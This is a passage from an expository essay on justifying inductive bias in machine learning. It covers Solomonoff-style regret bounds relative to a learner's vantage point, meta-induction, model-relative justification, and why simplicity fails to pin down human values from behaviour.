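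Such a sequence is unlikely to occur by accident, because it has to be built against one particular predictor. The choice of programming language is a more practical problem. As with compressed labels, the length of a translator between two languages limits how much the choice can matter, but this limit helps only when there is plenty of data. If the translator takes 1,000 bits in each direction, the total losses of the two mixtures differ by at most 1,000 bits. Blind guessing on 200 yes-or-no labels loses only 200 bits, so that limit is too loose to be useful on such a small dataset.

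There is also no limit to the translator's length. A suitable language gives the contrived cubic a short description, and another does the same for the rule that all emeralds are grue. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2015 proof by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter that versions of Solomonoff's prior can distribute their probability arbitrarily over the sequences of any given finite length. Any finite data set is therefore simple in some language.

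The proof also doesn't seem to depend on simplicity. One can derive the regret bound with any positive weights wᵢ in place of 2^(−Lᵢ), and the regret is then at most log₂(1/wᵢ). Sterkenburg points out that one can construct the same family of priors without any reference to program length. These predictors are reliable because they give every program some weight, and he does not see what a preference for simplicity adds. One reply is that the weights of infinitely many programs must add up to at most 1, so nearly all long programs have to get very small weights anyway. But this doesn't determine which of the shorter programs get the largest weights.

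### Simplicity from where the learner stands

Ebtekar and colleagues try to solve the language problem by measuring simplicity relative to the information a learner already has, which they call its *information vantage point*, rather than in absolute terms. Formally, they give the universal computer an extra read-only tape q that contains this information. For a modern AI developer, q might be a snapshot of the web, including its programming languages, data sets and trained models. A predictor is *accessible* if a short program can produce it using q.

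Their example is the text of *Hamlet*. One can specify it by writing out the whole play, giving a compressed version, giving a command that downloads it, or just writing "Text of Hamlet" if the reader knows where to find a copy. The length of the shortest specification depends on what is already available. Likewise, we can easily write a program that arrives at the rule f(x) = x after seeing only that 4 goes to 4, but to single out the contrived cubic, we would have to know all three observations first.

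Let M_q(x) be the probability that a program written by coin flips, with access to q, outputs a sequence that starts with x. This is Solomonoff's predictor from the vantage point q, and its total loss is −log₂ M_q(x). Let p be the code of a rival predictor, which gives x the probability μ_p(x), and let M_pq be the same as M_q but with access to p as well. The quantity

I_q(p : x) = log₂( M_pq(x) / M_q(x) )

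measures how many bits of information p contains about x beyond what is already in q. The theorem is that

(loss of M_q on x) − (loss of p on x) ≤ I_q(p : x) + c,

where the constant c depends only on the computer and not on p, q or x.

The proof starts from the left-hand side, which equals log₂( μ_p(x) / M_q(x) ). A random program with access to p has a fixed probability 2^(−c) of starting with the instruction to run p, so M_pq(x) is at least 2^(−c) μ_p(x). Replacing μ_p(x) with 2^c M_pq(x) therefore cannot decrease the expression, and it gives the right-hand side.

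The older bound allows a regret as large as the length of the rival's program. If the rival is a network whose code includes ten million random bits for its starting weights, the older bound allows a regret of ten million bits. The new bound does not count those bits, because they contain no information about the data. A rival whose code contained the test answers could do far better than M_q, but it would have to get that information from somewhere.

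A second theorem shows that nobody can create such information from nothing. Suppose a program of r bits uses q and any number of coin flips to write p. Then, up to a constant, the expected information in p about x is at most r bits, and the chance that it exceeds this by 20 bits is below one in a million. Ebtekar and colleagues apply this to human engineers. If all physical processes are computable, an engineer is in effect a program working from her own vantage point, so she can pass on information she has but cannot reliably write a predictor that does much better than M_q.

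They could have assumed instead that a simple process generates the data. They can then prove that M_q does nearly as well as the best possible predictor, with expected regret of at most the complexity of the process plus a constant. But they consider this guarantee weak, because our vantage point doesn't limit how complicated the world can be. Our vantage point does limit which rival predictors we could use.

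Even then, how to treat past experience remains a choice. Suppose the history is a long run of 0s. If the history counts as part of the sequence to be predicted, the probability of a 1 on the next bit goes to zero as the run gets longer. If the history is instead background on the tape q, that probability never falls below some fixed value, because a predictor that starts afresh must also do well relative to predictors that ignore the history. Starting afresh protects against a sudden change, but the bound on total regret grows in proportion to the number of separate episodes.

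The theory also suggests two possible explanations for shortcuts. Suppose an image classifier recognises water birds by the water behind them. If M_q would avoid this mistake given the same training data, a better general-purpose algorithm might avoid it too. If it would not, the training data and background information do not support the better answer, and people who get it right must be using information that the classifier lacks. Nobody can run M_q to find out which explanation applies.

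### Is it the only known answer?

Ebtekar and colleagues claim that this kind of theory provides the only known answer to the problem of learning a bias. They agree with Goldblum and colleagues, who compressed the labels of real data sets, that real data and networks share a kind of simplicity. But they ask what the simplicity is relative to, and note that an appeal to past success is circular. Their own guarantee is only that no realistic alternative would do much better than M_q, which leaves open whether M_q will predict well.

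Sterkenburg wrote about the general theory in March 2026 and does not discuss this version of it, but several of his criticisms carry over. No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, so the proof shows that an unusable method is nearly as good as every usable one. That would matter less if usable methods could approach Solomonoff's predictor step by step, as people hope when they call it a "gold standard". But Sterkenburg argues that *any* computable predictor counts as an approximation to it, given a suitable choice of language and limits on running time. The claim that deep learning approximates universal induction is therefore nearly empty unless someone specifies which version it approximates and by what measure.

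He finds the practical advice equally weak. Any approximation we can run loses the property that made the ideal attractive, its reliability on all computable sequences. In his view, the remaining advice is roughly to consider as many hypotheses as possible. He thinks researchers would do better to work out which biases their learners have and when those biases are appropriate. For example, Mingard and colleagues found that small networks prefer functions that compress well under a standard method. This interests him because it identifies one particular bias, but he does not think that linking it to a universal prior adds anything.

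The tape q partly answers the objection about language, because if we know a language that suits the problem, q contains it and we can refer to it briefly. Ebtekar and colleagues also suggest that everyone could agree on one simple reference computer, chosen to keep the constants small. But they also mention Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of every possible 410-page book, which is useless because the directions to a particular book would be as long as the book. Similarly, a choice of tape and computer helps only if it gives some things shorter descriptions than others. That preference is an inductive bias, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it to suit future data.

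The guarantee also depends on how we count losses. Under zero-one loss, which counts only right and wrong answers, M_q gets every bit of some sequence wrong, while either "always 0" or "always 1" gets at least half of them right. Those two rules contain almost no information about anything, so the regret bound fails. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that this sequence is unnatural because no computer could produce it, and they hope to prove a suitable bound in future work. The argument that engineers cannot outdo M_q also assumes that physical processes are computable, which we have only empirical reasons to believe.

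The theorem is an advance on the older regret bound, but it answers a narrower question than Hume's. It gives someone who has to predict a reason not to expect a much better method from the same starting point, but no reason to expect success. The claim that it is the only known answer is also too strong, because there are others that have a similar aim and that a computer can carry out.

### Following the best method so far

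Schurz's proposal is one of these. It builds on an idea from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that nobody can prove that induction will succeed and instead tried to show that it succeeds if any method does. Schurz applies this idea to any finite list of prediction methods available to us. A *meta-inductivist* tracks the record of every method on the list and gives more weight to those that have done well.

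This works because of a regret bound. If m methods each start with a weight of 1/m, the meta-inductivist loses at most log₂ m bits more than the best of them. For 1,000 methods this is less than 10 bits in total, however long the sequence is, and a computer that can run the methods can also do the calculation. The guarantee requires no assumption about the world. If a clairvoyant on the list made accurate predictions, the meta-inductivist would soon follow her. Schurz adds that ordinary inductive methods have had the best record so far, which gives us a reason to use them now. He thinks this avoids circularity because the argument for following the best record does not rely on past success.

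Wolpert replied in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-Induction* (2023), accepting Schurz's mathematics but denying that it solves Hume's problem. The no-free-lunch theorems compare the average errors of two learners, each taken separately, which remain equal under the uniform average. Schurz's guarantee, which Wolpert calls another kind of free lunch, concerns how the errors of different methods are related on the same sequence. If the sequence consists of coin flips, each of the 1,000 methods will be right about half the time in the long run, and so will anyone who follows the best of them.

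Wolpert also objects to the prior that Schurz prefers to the coin-flip prior. Schurz's prior treats all frequencies of 1s as equally likely, like the prior over the number of tasty kinds of bowl that allowed learning in the oatmeal task. Wolpert argues that thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict it. If he is right, this counts against the prior but not the regret bound, which doesn't use that prior.

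The bound is limited in two ways when applied to a trained network. First, it covers only the total loss over a whole sequence. If one method has been right for a million rounds and then begins to fail, the meta-inductivist fails with it until the weights it gives to each method have shifted. Second, those weights can shift only if the right answer arrives after each prediction. A network that labels new photographs gets no such feedback when nobody checks its labels, so the guarantee does not cover it.

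### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that we need a general assumption about the world. They build on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accuses Hume of a logical error. Every inductive inference requires some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all require the same one, just as it doesn't follow from everyone having a mother that we all have the same mother. Someone who predicts the taste of oatmeal relies on assumptions about oatmeal and doesn't need a theory of the uniformity of nature.

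The standard learners that Sterkenburg and Grünwald call model-dependent fit this local picture, since the user supplies a model (a hypothesis class, a prior or a list of candidate learners) along with the data. They argue that the most we can ask of such a method is that it does well relative to that model, and we can often prove that it does.

Wolpert's own example, cross-validation, is a good test case. Suppose a simple version uses half of n examples to train m candidates and the other half to choose between them. The expected risk of the chosen candidate exceeds that of the best one by at most √(ln m / n), whatever distribution the examples come from. Anti-cross-validation comes similarly close to the *worst* candidate. So anyone who accepts the i.i.d. assumption and thinks the candidates include a good learner has a reason to prefer cross-validation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald can't imagine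 a condition that would support anti-cross-validation in the same way.

Bayesian learning has a similar justification. If a prior expresses what someone believes, that person must believe that the classifier calculated from it has the lowest expected risk. If they chose the prior for convenience, theorems show that the method will still approach the best predictions its model allows, provided the model is correct and the prior gives suitable weight to all parts of it.

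This explains why we can call some methods sensible without refuting Hume, but it doesn't justify the model. Any reason to expect a good learner on the list will rest on earlier inferences, which had assumptions of their own, so the result is a regress instead of a circle. The philosopher Samir Okasha finds a regress less troubling than a circle because at each step we defend a specific claim that we can investigate, whereas Hume's opponent has to defend one enormous claim that nobody can test. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think that settles the matter. They write that the regress soon leads out of machine learning and ends at the original problem of induction.

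Deep learning fits this account less well than older methods do because, as they acknowledge, its method and model are hard to separate. The user of a large network chooses an architecture and a training procedure, but nobody writes down the preference among functions that results from them. Until researchers find out what that preference is, it is hard to justify the method relative to a model.

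### Where simplicity cannot help

In the cases so far, the rival hypotheses disagree about something we could in principle observe, such as whether the emerald of 2031 is green or blue. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, examine a problem in which the rivals agree on every possible observation. They ask whether a learner could infer a person's values from their behaviour, a method some researchers hope to use to give AI systems suitable goals.

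People make mistakes, so their behaviour depends on both their values and how well they pursue them. Let R be a person's *reward function*, which records how much they value each outcome, and let p be their *planner*, which turns those values into actions, with the errors they tend to make. Together they produce the *policy* π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. A chess player who gives away her queen may have blundered while trying to win, or she may have wanted to lose the queen. The learner has to recover R from π alone.

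Many other pairs give the same policy. One consists of a perfectly rational planner and a reward function that values doing whatever π prescribes, so the person never makes a mistake. In another, the planner carries out π whatever the reward function is, and the person wants nothing. A third has the reward function −R and a planner that reverses the sign of any reward function it receives, then does what p would do. The two sign changes cancel, so this pair describes someone who behaves exactly like the real person but hates everything that person loves.

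A preference for short descriptions does not reliably pick out the true pair. Changing two signs takes only a few bits, so the reversed pair is almost as simple as the true one, and which is shorter can depend on the language. The other two pairs need only a description of π and a short instruction. Anyone who has the true pair can calculate π from it, so describing π takes at most a few bits more than describing the pair. It may well take far fewer, because π does not specify how to divide behaviour into values and mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that the true pair takes 10,000 bits and π takes 9,000. Solomonoff's weights for the flawless person and for the person who wants nothing are then each about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight for the true account.

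More data cannot correct this, because all of these pairs fit the complete policy, whereas in the oatmeal task, tasting the last two kinds of bowl would settle the question. Choosing a language in which human-like planners have short descriptions would itself be an assumption about which actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative* assumptions, which observing behaviour cannot provide. One such assumption is that when people say they regret an action, it was usually a mistake. A record of behaviour can't confirm this, because expressing regret is also behaviour, and the rival pairs all account for it equally well.
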